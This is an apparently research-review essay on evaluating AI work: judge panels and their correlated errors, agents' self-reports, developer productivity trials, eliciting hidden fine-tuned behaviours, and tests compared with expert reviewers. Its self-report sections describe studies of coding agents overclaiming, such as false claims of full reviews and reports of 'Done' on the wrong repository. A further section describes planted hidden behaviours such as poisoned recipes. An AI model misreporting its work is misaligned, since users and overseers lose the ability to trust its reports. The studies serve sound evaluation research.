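Kohli measured the effective number directly. Nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. Three datasets test inference, such as whether one sentence follows from another. For these, 100 people labeled each question, and the majority label counts as correct. In the fourth, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two chatbot answers. Kohli predicted the accuracy of independent judges by simulating nine judges with the same error rates as the models, but whose mistakes were related only through the difficulty of the item.

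| | Effective number of judges | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI the average correlation was 0.391, which limits a panel of any size to about 2.6 effective judges. Five judges provided 1.96 effective judges, and the other four added only 0.22. Having the models reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Giving more accurate judges more weight, or estimating each judge's typical mistakes and correcting for them, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the prediction.

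Using judges from different model families reduced correlation very little. Pairs from different families had an average correlation 0.047 lower than pairs from the same family, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.603), was from different families.

Part of the correlation comes from the questions. Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagree, and a judge that departs from a narrow human majority may not be wrong in any useful sense. Panels of ten simulated people, drawn from the recorded human labels, also counted as only 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters, though that is still about twice the figure for the models.

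Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, extended the test to 32 models, using the same three kinds of inference question. By Kohli's measure the panels counted as 1.97 to 2.23 votes, so more than tripling the number of judges made almost no difference. They also measured how closely the panel's split of votes matched the split among people, which matters when a question has no single right answer. By that measure, the 32 models did as well as a random sample of 2.3 to 3.75 people.

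These results agree with those of Verga and colleagues more closely than Kohli implies. Kohli explains the difference by suggesting that the earlier study compared its panel with the average judge, but that study reported every judge separately, and on question answering its panel also hardly improved on its best member. A panel is mainly useful when nobody knows which judge is best, since finding out requires items with known answers. On MNLI the nine judges averaged 67.5%, so an evaluator who picked one at random would on average do 4.5 points worse than the panel.

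Careful selection can also help. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them with judges that made different errors. This raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and increased diversity, on their measure, by 25% to 56%. The judges they removed ranked among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. Finding such replacements requires human labels, because an evaluator has to check the judges' answers to distinguish a weak judge that errs differently from one that is merely weak.

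### Judges of a different design

If language models make similar errors because they are trained similarly, a different kind of judge might make different errors. Rao and Callison-Burch tested two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which read a rubric and return a probability for each permitted answer without writing text. They compared each with three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on work that people had already rated.

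In the 84 cases where Jev was most confident in a wrong verdict, the three language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of their 252 verdicts (96.0%). If the errors had been independent, about half of the 252 would have matched, given how often each language model gave that answer elsewhere. For the Decider, the share was 86.5%, compared with 47.9% expected if errors were independent.

Some of these "errors" are disputable. Among items rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about. The raters' different instructions may also have shifted every judge's verdicts in the same direction. The Decider is less separate from ordinary language models than its output suggests, because Perplexity built it from a Qwen model and its training code uses labels from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family as one of the judges.

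No jury that took the median of its judges' verdicts was significantly more accurate than the best of the judges it was compared with. Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a cascade, in which a decision model settles the cases it is confident about and passes the others to a language model. This often cut costs by more than half but gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when the confidence threshold was chosen in hindsight.

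### Family ties within a panel

A panel can also favour one of the systems it compares. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight model families compare answers from the same four families. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts. No judge rated its own answers, so the study separates a judge's preference for its model family from a preference for its own answers.

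As with self-preference, a judge may favour its family's answers because they are better, and Qwen's were the strongest in the study. Awuni and colleagues therefore held the answers fixed and compared the judges:

| Family that wrote the answers | Support from the judge of the same family | Average support from the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
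| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

(The Llama difference was calculated from unrounded figures.) Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would have shown a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi, although the two judges were equally biased.

The preference remained when the researchers controlled statistically for quality, using measures that included two human annotators' verdicts on a subset of the answers. It shrank by 61% when they controlled for how predictable the text was to each judge. Judges may therefore favour writing that resembles what they would produce, though the researchers caution that this doesn't establish the cause.

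A judge from the same model family as a candidate can change the outcome of a close comparison. When a panel included one such judge, 18.5% of the pairwise results differed from those of a panel with one judge per family. However, these judges were weak, reversing 55.4% of their verdicts when the order of the answers changed, and a panel of stronger models might be more stable. Evaluators can test whether a result depends on a single judge by removing each one in turn and seeing whether the winner changes.

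### Rotating the judges

Having every judge score every output multiplies the number of judgments by the size of the panel. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) propose rotating the judges across tasks instead. With five judges, the first scores the first task, the second scores the second, and so on, until the first judge returns for the sixth. Each judge scores an equal share of every system's work, so the judges' average strictness cancels out even though only one judge scores each output.

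The judges in this data varied widely in strictness. On a set of chatbot questions, Gemini 3 Flash gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an average of 9.62 out of 10, while GPT-5.2 gave it 7.91. The judges were also stricter with some systems than with others, so the choice of judge could change which system won.

Zhu and colleagues tested four ways of allocating five judge calls per question on five systems. They drew repeated samples from their data and counted how often the top system differed from the one the full panel ranked first on all the data.

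| Use of five judge calls per question | Different winner from the full panel |
|---|---|
| One judge scores five answers | 51.3% |
| A randomly chosen judge scores each of five answers | 32.8% |
| All five judges score the same answer | 27.2% |
| Five judges in rotation score one answer each | 20.0% |

Rotating the judges worked better than having all five score the same answer because rotation sampled five answers from each system, which also averages out the luck of a single good or bad answer. On a second benchmark, for mental-health conversations, using a single judge changed the winner in 20% of samples, while none of the three ways of using several judges changed it in any sample.

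The experiment compares rotation with the panel's own average, not with human verdicts or known answers. Rotation reproduces the panel's result at lower cost, but it also reproduces any mistake that all five judges make. It suits an evaluator who already trusts a panel and wants to pay less for it.

### What a unanimous verdict supports

When several judges agree, the verdict doesn't depend on which of them did the scoring. This form of reliability is useful for screening. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, used it to narrow the choice of judges for an AI coach for dental hygiene students before involving experts. They have not yet carried out the independent expert grading that would test the judges' accuracy.

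Disagreement is just as hard to interpret without such grading. One of DeShong and colleagues' judges reported invented facts in the coach's answers that the other four did not. Its reports may have been false alarms, or the other judges may have missed real errors. A majority vote would have dismissed the reports in either case.

In Kohli's data, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the MNLI questions, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. If the judges had been equally accurate but independent, about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong. Treating their matching verdicts as independent would therefore underestimate the risk of error by a factor of several hundred. Unanimity was still informative, since the panel's accuracy fell to 63.1% when at least one judge disagreed.

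The web shop can measure this risk for its own panel by taking patches whose quality it knows from sound tests or careful review and counting how often the panel's unanimous verdicts on them are wrong, separately for passes and fails. If 100 unanimous passes contain no mistake, the true error rate could still be about 3%. That is low enough for many purposes, but well above the near-zero rate calculated by assuming the judges' votes are independent.

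The test patches should also be as hard as the ones the panel will judge. Correct answers are easiest to establish for easy items, but judges' errors may overlap less on those items. Kohli's nine judges counted as 2.67 independent judges on the MNLI questions where at least 80% of people agreed, and as 2.18 on the whole set. A company that tests its panel only on clear cases will probably overestimate how independent the judges are on doubtful ones.

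## Self-report by AI systems and by their users

The judges on a panel may share many blind spots, but most of them had no part in the work. When an agent reports on its own work, any mistakes it made can carry over into the report. Suppose the web shop's agent overlooks the phone app. It fixes and tests the website, then reports that customers can no longer pay twice. The agent may not be hiding anything, since the same oversight explains why the app is still broken and why the report doesn't mention it.

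Smyth and colleagues offer two possible explanations for *overclaiming*, which means reporting work or success that the system's own records do not support. The first is that the people or models that grade an agent during training may see mainly its final message. An agent could then earn high marks by claiming in one sentence that it tested the phone app, without taking the dozens of steps that testing may require. The second is that the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported. Nothing then taught them to distinguish finishing a task from announcing that they had finished it, and the difference appeared only on longer work. Smyth and colleagues tested neither explanation, but they note that OpenAI traced false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts.

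### Agents' reports compared with their records

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to measure how often agents overclaim. Each agent receives a folder of files, with instructions to review them and explain how it scoped the review. For example, one task is to audit a billing service for security problems, and another is to vet a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files fit within the amount of text each model can process at once, so no agent has to skip any for lack of room.

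A program then searches each run's log for the contents of the files. It counts a file as opened if the agent, or any subagent it delegated work to, saw even one line unique to that file. This rule is generous enough that 17.8% of the runs counted as opening every file covered less than half of the lines.

The study tested 12 models on five such tasks, with 20 runs per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs. In 774 of them (67.9%), the agent never opened at least one file. The researchers had also planted defects in the files, so they could see what each review missed:

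| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and disclosed it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |

Smyth and colleagues call the reports in the last two rows misleading. These reports make up 622 of the 774 incomplete runs, or 80.4%. The share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Grok 4.6 falsely claimed a full review in only 10% of its incomplete runs, but in another 66% it did not mention that the review was incomplete, so counting only false statements would understate how often its reports were misleading.

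These figures also show that a claim of full review is weak evidence on such tasks. Even if all 366 complete runs ended with that claim, it would have been true in only 366 of 775 cases (47%).

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file (58.2% against 32.4%). This ratio is rough because it pools all five tasks, and some had defects that were harder to spot. Unread text is the main cause of the misses, since agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. The false claim doesn't cause the misses, but it hides from the user that text went unread.

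More capable models in the same family were no more candid about incomplete reviews. Requiring agents to use subagents didn't make them more candid either. In a further 1,200 runs with six models, this requirement increased the share of runs in which agents opened every file, but 83–100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. OpenAI had tried to reduce o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out later, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading.

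The two main percentages rest on different kinds of evidence. A program checked which files each agent opened, but a model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, decided whether the report disclosed the gap. The judge had a list of the unopened files, which made its job easier. Smyth and colleagues also made the tasks demanding on purpose. They developed them mainly by trying versions on Claude Opus, and used large collections of files partly because smaller ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming. The 67.9% therefore applies to long, tedious reviews, not to agents' work in general.

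### Reports in real projects

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied 435 work reports from 500 randomly chosen sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents in public projects. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and the agent's commands, and another verified the result.

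In 162 of the reports (37.24%), at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they established. Of these, 57 contained three or more such claims. Yang and colleagues present the percentage as a description of their sample, not an estimate for all coding agents. The developers had chosen to share their logs, and abandoned sessions may be missing. The percentage could also be too low for the sample itself, because a claim that nobody could check did not count against a report.

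The researchers examined 339 other claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated the agent's success. The rest included wrong counts, results credited to the wrong version of the code, and guesses about causes that agents stated as fact.

Many of the false claims were made by agents that had done real work. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the code and reported "Done", but it had used the wrong repository, so the proposal the user was waiting for had not changed. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program the plugin had to work with. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt. A real test result makes reports like these more persuasive, even though it doesn't establish what the agent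 claims.

Correcting a false claim took a median of three further messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. These figures cover only the errors that users noticed.

A report can still be useful as a list of things to check. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra that extracts each claim from a report and looks for support in the log. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model found only 60% when simply asked whether the report contained any unfaithful claims. Both results were measured against the researchers' own annotations. Some of the detector's alarms seem too strict. For example, it flagged an agent's claim that a successful installation had created a file, even though such installations normally create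 that file.

### Predictions of success

An agent can also estimate how likely its work is to be correct. If the estimates were accurate, the web shop could accept patches with a 95% chance of success and send the doubtful ones to a maintainer. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The estimates came from a second agent using the same model as the first. It could read the task, the patch and the surrounding code but couldn't run anything.

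OpenAI estimated in an audit that about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark are broken, so some of the apparent failures may have been good patches. The last column of the table is based on the most generous assumption, that the tests rejected a good patch on every broken task.

| Model | Average predicted success | Measured success | Highest plausible success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 65% |
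| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 57% |

All three models were overconfident even on that assumption, although Claude was only slightly so. The true gaps are probably much closer to the measured ones, since a patch for a broken task can also be bad.

The estimates barely distinguished good patches from bad ones. This is a more serious problem than a constant overestimate, which the company could correct by subtracting the same amount from every estimate. Kaddour and colleagues measured the chance that a randomly chosen successful patch had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one. It was 58% for GPT, 51% for Gemini and 55% for Claude, compared with 50% for guesswork.

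Estimates made before work began did slightly better on this measure, at 62%, 53% and 64%. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, but one example suggests how a finished patch might mislead a reviewer. For a task to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the initial estimate was 45%, because the solution required an exact name that the agent couldn't look up. After reading a plausible patch, the reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

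Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the patch was correct, reduced overconfidence. The share of failed patches rated at least 70% likely to succeed fell from 72% to 45%. But GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad patches, so subtracting a constant from them would have had about the same effect. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for bad patches than for good ones, which would be a real improvement if it held up in a larger sample.

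Self-preference doesn't explain the overconfidence. GPT's estimates were 23 points higher for its own patches than for another model's, but Gemini's were 19 points higher for GPT's patches than for its own. Both were too optimistic about either model's patches.

### Developers' estimates of their own speed

People who use AI also misjudge what it does for them. In a trial in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list tasks from their own projects and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Afterwards the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but their recorded times showed that tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Their estimate was therefore about 40 percentage points too high, and it would still be more than 20 points too high if the true slowdown were only 2%.

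A developer who finishes a task with AI can't observe how long it would have taken without AI, so AI's effect on speed is harder to report than, for example, whether the work was enjoyable.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that with AI, the original developers' tasks took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers' tasks took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). It warned that these estimates were unreliable.

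The main problem was selection. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose developers have 100 tasks, each of which takes ten hours without AI. AI cuts 40 of them to four hours and makes no difference to the other 60, so it saves 24% of the total time. If the developers keep 30 of those 40 tasks out of the trial, AI saves only 9% of the time on the remaining 70. Random assignment can't correct this, because it balances only the tasks that enter the trial.

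METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some participants. Developers who ran several agents at once couldn't say how long each task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks for which he wasn't allowed to use AI. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the trial showed, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much larger.

The first trial is a good reason not to trust people's own estimates of their speed. The second shows that a measurement can fail too, and self-report helped expose the failure. METR asked developers why they were withholding tasks and learned the reason. The recorded times alone would have shown a small benefit and given no reason to suspect that the most suitable tasks were missing.

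### A survey of 349 workers

METR then surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. The survey distinguished between speed and value. For example, a researcher who uses AI to build an attractive dashboard that nobody needs has worked much faster but produced little of value.

The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three differently worded questions about value, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much. Working three times as fast cuts the time a task takes by 67%, while METR's second trial found reductions of 18% and 4%. The trial missed some of the best tasks for AI, and the tools had improved by the time of the survey, so the figures need not match. But the gap is large, and METR's earlier trial suggests that much of it comes from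 respondents overestimating their speedup.

METR also had doubts about the survey responses. Its staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the earlier misjudgement. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

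Most answers were reasonably consistent with one another, and METR removed only ten people for implausible replies. That makes the answers fairly reliable but not necessarily valid, since someone who overestimates the benefit of AI can do so on every question.

METR still recommends surveys because they are cheap, cover many kinds of work and can address questions that a trial could not easily answer. It advises asking managers or people who study productivity, who may judge the gains more accurately than the workers.

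### Anthropic's index of its own automation

A company that reports on its own use of its own models combines both kinds of self-report. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) makes a sound case for such reports, arguing that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development and that only evidence from inside the companies can. Few other sources of evidence are as close to the question as internal records.

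In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic, which sells Claude, acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, so the model judge and the system it rates come from the same family.

If the raters were equally lenient in both months, the rise in the index would be better evidence than its level. But their leniency might have changed as Claude took on longer tasks, where it is harder to tell who contributed the important ideas. Outsiders can't easily check this because the work is internal. Anthropic could make the index much stronger evidence by having researchers rate a random sample independently and publishing how closely their ratings agree.

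### Behaviours that tests may never find

Self-report is most valuable when nobody knows what to test. Developers often *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. This can leave it with a behaviour that appears only under rare conditions. For example, a model might give safe recipes for every dish except fish, to which it adds something poisonous. An evaluator who never asks about fish won't find the fault, and no test suite can try every possible trigger. But the model may contain information that describes the behaviour it has learned.

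Models usually don't reveal such behaviours when asked. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, developed a way to make them do so, which requires access to the model's internals and its fine-tuning data. They run the model on its fine-tuning examples and on ordinary prompts, and record its *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The average difference between the two sets of activations marks what the model learned. They then train a small add-on, called an adapter, while the model answers general questions, such as whether anything is unusual about its replies. The training pushes the activations towards this marker to keep the learned behaviour active. A second training objective keeps the model describing the behaviour in plain English, because a model that had learned to switch to French might otherwise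 reply in French.

The method was tested on eight fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. Each version answered each of 100 questions five times, and a question counted as a hit if a model judge found the target behaviour in at least one of the five answers.

| | New method | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Average hit rate | 66% | 39% |
| Answers that described a wrong behaviour | 29% | 59% |

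The earlier method trains one adapter on many models and applies it to new models. It nearly always succeeded with some behaviours and nearly always failed with others.

The hit rate overstates how useful the answers are to an auditor who doesn't know the hidden behaviour, because she can't tell which of the five is right. Since 29% of all answers name a wrong behaviour, each one is only a hypothesis, but she can test it. If an answer mentions dangerous advice, she can give the model several hundred varied requests and check whether any of its responses contain such advice.

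One experiment suggests that the adapter describes what the model has learned rather than summarising the training data, which the auditor already has. Kutsyk and Zieliński applied their method to a model at several stages of learning to answer in French after a rare trigger. The training examples were the same throughout. When the model had barely learned the behaviour, at most 8% of the questions produced a correct description, but more than half did once it had mostly learned it.

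Some answers also went beyond the examples. One model had learned only to give wrong answers to trivia questions but gave false answers to other questions too. The judge classed 420 of its 500 answers as descriptions of this general tendency. Across three such models, independent raters accepted only about 30% of the answers the judge had classed as general, so 420 is probably too high.

This method seems to me more like a measurement than ordinary testimony, because the adapter makes the model use internal information that it would otherwise leave out of its answer. Somebody still has to check the resulting sentences, and so far the method has succeeded mainly on behaviours that researchers planted in small models.

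### Admissions and claims of success

Agents sometimes volunteer that they have not finished a task. It matters whether these admissions deserve more trust than claims of success, because if users could rely on them, they would only need to check the claims of success.

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 25 tasks in building, extending or improving AI agents. For tasks that involved building an agent from scratch or improving an existing one, it compared the models' final reports with the work logs, the delivered files and the feedback the models had received.

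| Final report | Number | Contradicted by the records |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed completion | 40 | 9 |
| Admitted partial completion or failure | 21 | 0 |

In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. In another, Qwen3.6 reported that its research agent was validated and all its citations were in order, just after receiving feedback that no citations matched.

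A difference as large as 9 out of 40 against 0 out of 21 would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the reports were independent, but they are not fully independent because the same five models wrote them all. With only 21 admissions, the true rate of false admissions could still be around 14%.

I doubt that the count of zero false admissions means as much as it appears to. The agents that the models built from scratch scored an average of 11.2 out of 100 on new cases, and 20 of the 50 scored zero. When nearly all the work falls short, an admission of partial failure is almost certain to be correct. A model that admitted failure every time without looking at its work would also have made no false admissions. OverclaimBench can't settle the question either, because it counts admissions only among incomplete reviews, where no admission of failure can be false. A better test would use tasks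 that agents usually complete and count how often they wrongly report failure.

The 31 other claims of completion are also weaker than they look in the table. Wang and colleagues counted a claim against a model only if it conflicted with the records of the work, not if the delivered agent failed on the new cases. A model could therefore deliver a useless agent and claim completion without having the claim counted against it.

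There is still good reason to give admissions more credit, because an agent that admits a gap risks a lower rating, so training is less likely to teach it to invent one. This advantage could disappear if developers reward admissions heavily, since a model might then learn to add a few to every report. It is also smaller when an admission follows a complaint, because models tend to agree with their users. Yang and colleagues began with 395 claims that agents had withdrawn when challenged, and couldn't determine from the records whether 56 of those claims had been wrong.

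Even when an agent admits one gap, the rest of its work may be unreliable. In OverclaimBench, the agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 76.8% of the planted defects, more than any other group, so their users could not have relied even on the part the agents had finished.

For the web shop, the consequences of error support the same conclusion. If the agent wrongly reports that it did not test the phone app, the company loses a few minutes on an unnecessary test, but if it wrongly reports that the app works, customers pay twice. The company can therefore act on an unprompted admission at once, but should ask for the evidence behind a claim of success. Yang and colleagues suggest that such a claim should specify the code version, the test conditions, the supporting record and anything left unchecked.

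An agent could satisfy a suspicious reader by claiming almost nothing, but its reports would then be useless. Yang and colleagues therefore propose testing evaluators with three reports on the same piece of work: one overstated, one accurate, and one so cautious that it denies real progress. The evaluator should give the work the same score each time and give full marks for reporting only to the accurate report.

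## Tests, human experts and model judges compared on the same work

To see whether two kinds of evidence conflict, researchers have to apply both to the same outputs. If 60% of one agent's patches pass tests and maintainers accept 30% of another's, the difference may come from the agents rather than from how their work was judged. Few studies score the same work both ways, because expert time is expensive.

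### Patches that passed the tests

In March 2026 METR published such a comparison for SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's 12 projects, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged into their official code. They decided whether to accept each patch or request changes, and METR did not tell them where any patch came from.

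The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although all of them had originally been merged. On average they rated these patches as 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over small problems. To correct for this strictness, METR divides the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a 34% rate becomes 50%. All the human patches pass the tests, so the test scores need no adjustment.

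| | Pass the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 58% | 23% | 34.9 |
| Adjusted for the human baseline | 58% | 33% | 24.2 |

(METR reports the gaps, and the approximate percentages follow from them. They are averages over the five models, and a patch that failed the tests counts as refused.)

The adjustment is a special case of the formula that estimates a true rate from the observed rate and a check's two error rates. It assumes that maintainers wrongly reject 32% of good patches and never accept a bad one. The second assumption favors the models. If maintainers wrongly accepted 10% of the bad patches that had passed the tests, the adjusted gap would be about 28 points.

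The baseline is also uncertain, because it comes from only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for such patches could be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. METR's standard error of 2.7 points doesn't include this uncertainty. The human patches are also part of the projects' public code, so a maintainer may have remembered some of them and accepted them more readily. In that case, the 68% baseline is too high and the adjusted gap is too wide.

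The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal. Some patches did not fix the reported problem, and some fixed it but broke other code. These are ordinary false passes, since the tests should have caught them. Other patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests did not measure. Models with nearly equal test results differed in this second kind of fault. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 60, 61 and 63 of the 95 problems. But the maintainers judged Sonnet 4.5's code better than Opus 4's, and GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

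The difference looks even larger when expressed as a time horizon. Based on test results, Sonnet 4.5 solves half of the tasks that take people about 50 minutes, but that length falls to about eight minutes when maintainers judge the work. METR considers the direction robust but the values unstable, because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. It puts even less weight on signs that the gap is widening. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this estimate shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best of their time.

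METR's main caution is that the agents had only one attempt, whereas a programmer usually gets comments and revises the patch. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style faults. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work.

The review also differed from ordinary review. The maintainers could not run the usual automatic checks, and METR told them that the patches had passed a test-based grader. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed patches for each of Sphinx and pytest, so pytest's larger gap could reflect either the project's standards or the reviewer's. The newest model in the study is Sonnet 4.5, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

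### The earlier study of 18 tasks

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* had found a similar gap on a much smaller scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks came from METR's trial of how AI affects developers' speed and had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the hidden tests in 38% of its runs, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

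METR's staff then read one patch for each of 15 tasks and found none that a project could merge as it stood. Only four of the patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting faults, and one did not do what the task required. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a patch that had passed, about a third as long as the original work took.

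Four patches is a very small sample. Even if half of all passing patches were mergeable, a sample of four would contain none about 6% of the time. The reviewers did not maintain the projects, and they did not score the human patches by the same standard, so unusually strict reviewing could explain part of the result. The March study corrected both faults. It also had a lower bar, which explains why some patches now got through. Its reviewers ignored missing tests, which had been enough to fail a patch in August.

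### Good patches that the tests rejected

In its main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. METR's own check supported this assumption, as the tests had wrongly rejected work on only one of 27 problems. However, OpenAI audited the same benchmark and found flaws in most of the problems it examined.

The two organisations asked different questions and chose their cases differently. OpenAI examined problems that a strong model kept failing. METR's 31 failed patches were left over from a pilot and a later check, so they were not a random sample, and they came from models that still got many problems wrong.

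An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 80 of the benchmark's 500 problems have tests that reject every good patch, and that the tests for the other 420 are perfect. The share of failures that are good patches then depends on the model:

| Share of problems for which the model writes a good patch | Patches that fail the tests | Good patches among them |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 332 | 32 (10%) |
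| 85% | 143 | 68 (48%) |

The tests are identical in both rows. As a model improves, its real failures disappear but the unfair rejections remain, so auditors who examine the tests that strong models fail will find that a high proportion are bad. METR's assumption was fairly safe for the models it studied, and correcting for the one error it found hardly changed its results. It would be much riskier for the models of late 2026, so a repeat of the study should also send failed patches to the maintainers.

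### Clinicians and model judges in Rwanda

Medical advice has no test suite, so researchers compare model judges with clinicians. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) used questions that Rwandan community health workers had written to simulate requests for clinical advice. The study randomly sampled 524 "query-response pairs", each a question with answers from several models and a local clinician, for about 3,000 answers in all. Most of the pairs were in English, and 108 were in Kinyarwanda.

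Six doctors from a Rwandan district hospital, each with three to five years' experience, worked in two groups. In each group, two doctors scored every answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus, likelihood of harm and understanding of local conditions. When their scores differed by more than one point, they discussed the answer with a third doctor. Five model judges scored the same answers using the same criteria and four examples of human scoring.

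A judge matched the doctors on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score lay within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching them on four of the 11 criteria. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, matched on three, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS matched on none. GPT-5 was too harsh on eight criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight.

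Combining the judges into a jury cancelled out only some of these opposite errors. A simple average of the five judges matched the doctors on one criterion, fewer than Claude or MedGemma matched alone. The best jury, which gave most of the weight to Claude and Gemini, matched them on five. Williams and colleagues chose its weights to fit these doctors' scores, so it might do less well on new answers.

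Every judge and every jury failed on demographic bias, the criterion that covers unfair assumptions about a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or income. The judges gave almost all answers a perfect score, while the doctors saw bias in some of them. The doctors may have been wrong about particular answers, but a judge that gives everything a perfect score provides no information about bias, even though a jury of such judges would agree unanimously. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) reports a milder version of this in another study of health chatbots, where two model judges gave near-maximum scores and human scores were lower and more varied.

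The doctors favoured answers by other clinicians. Their odds of giving these answers a higher score were 2.65 times as great, a stronger preference than any model judge showed for answers from its own model family. Williams and colleagues call this a bias, although local clinicians may also have written advice that suited Rwandan practice better. The model judges favoured longer answers more than the doctors did. A standard increase in length multiplied the odds of a higher score by 1.20 for the doctors, 2.57 for Claude and 3.38 for Gemini.

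The low count of matches may partly reflect the prompt and the scoring scale. Williams and colleagues gave the judges a simple prompt, without Rwandan guidelines, and acknowledge that a fuller one might narrow the gap. They also note that GPT-4.1 did much better on HealthBench, where it had to decide whether an answer met a specific requirement. Scoring a general quality out of five depends more on each judge's own standard.

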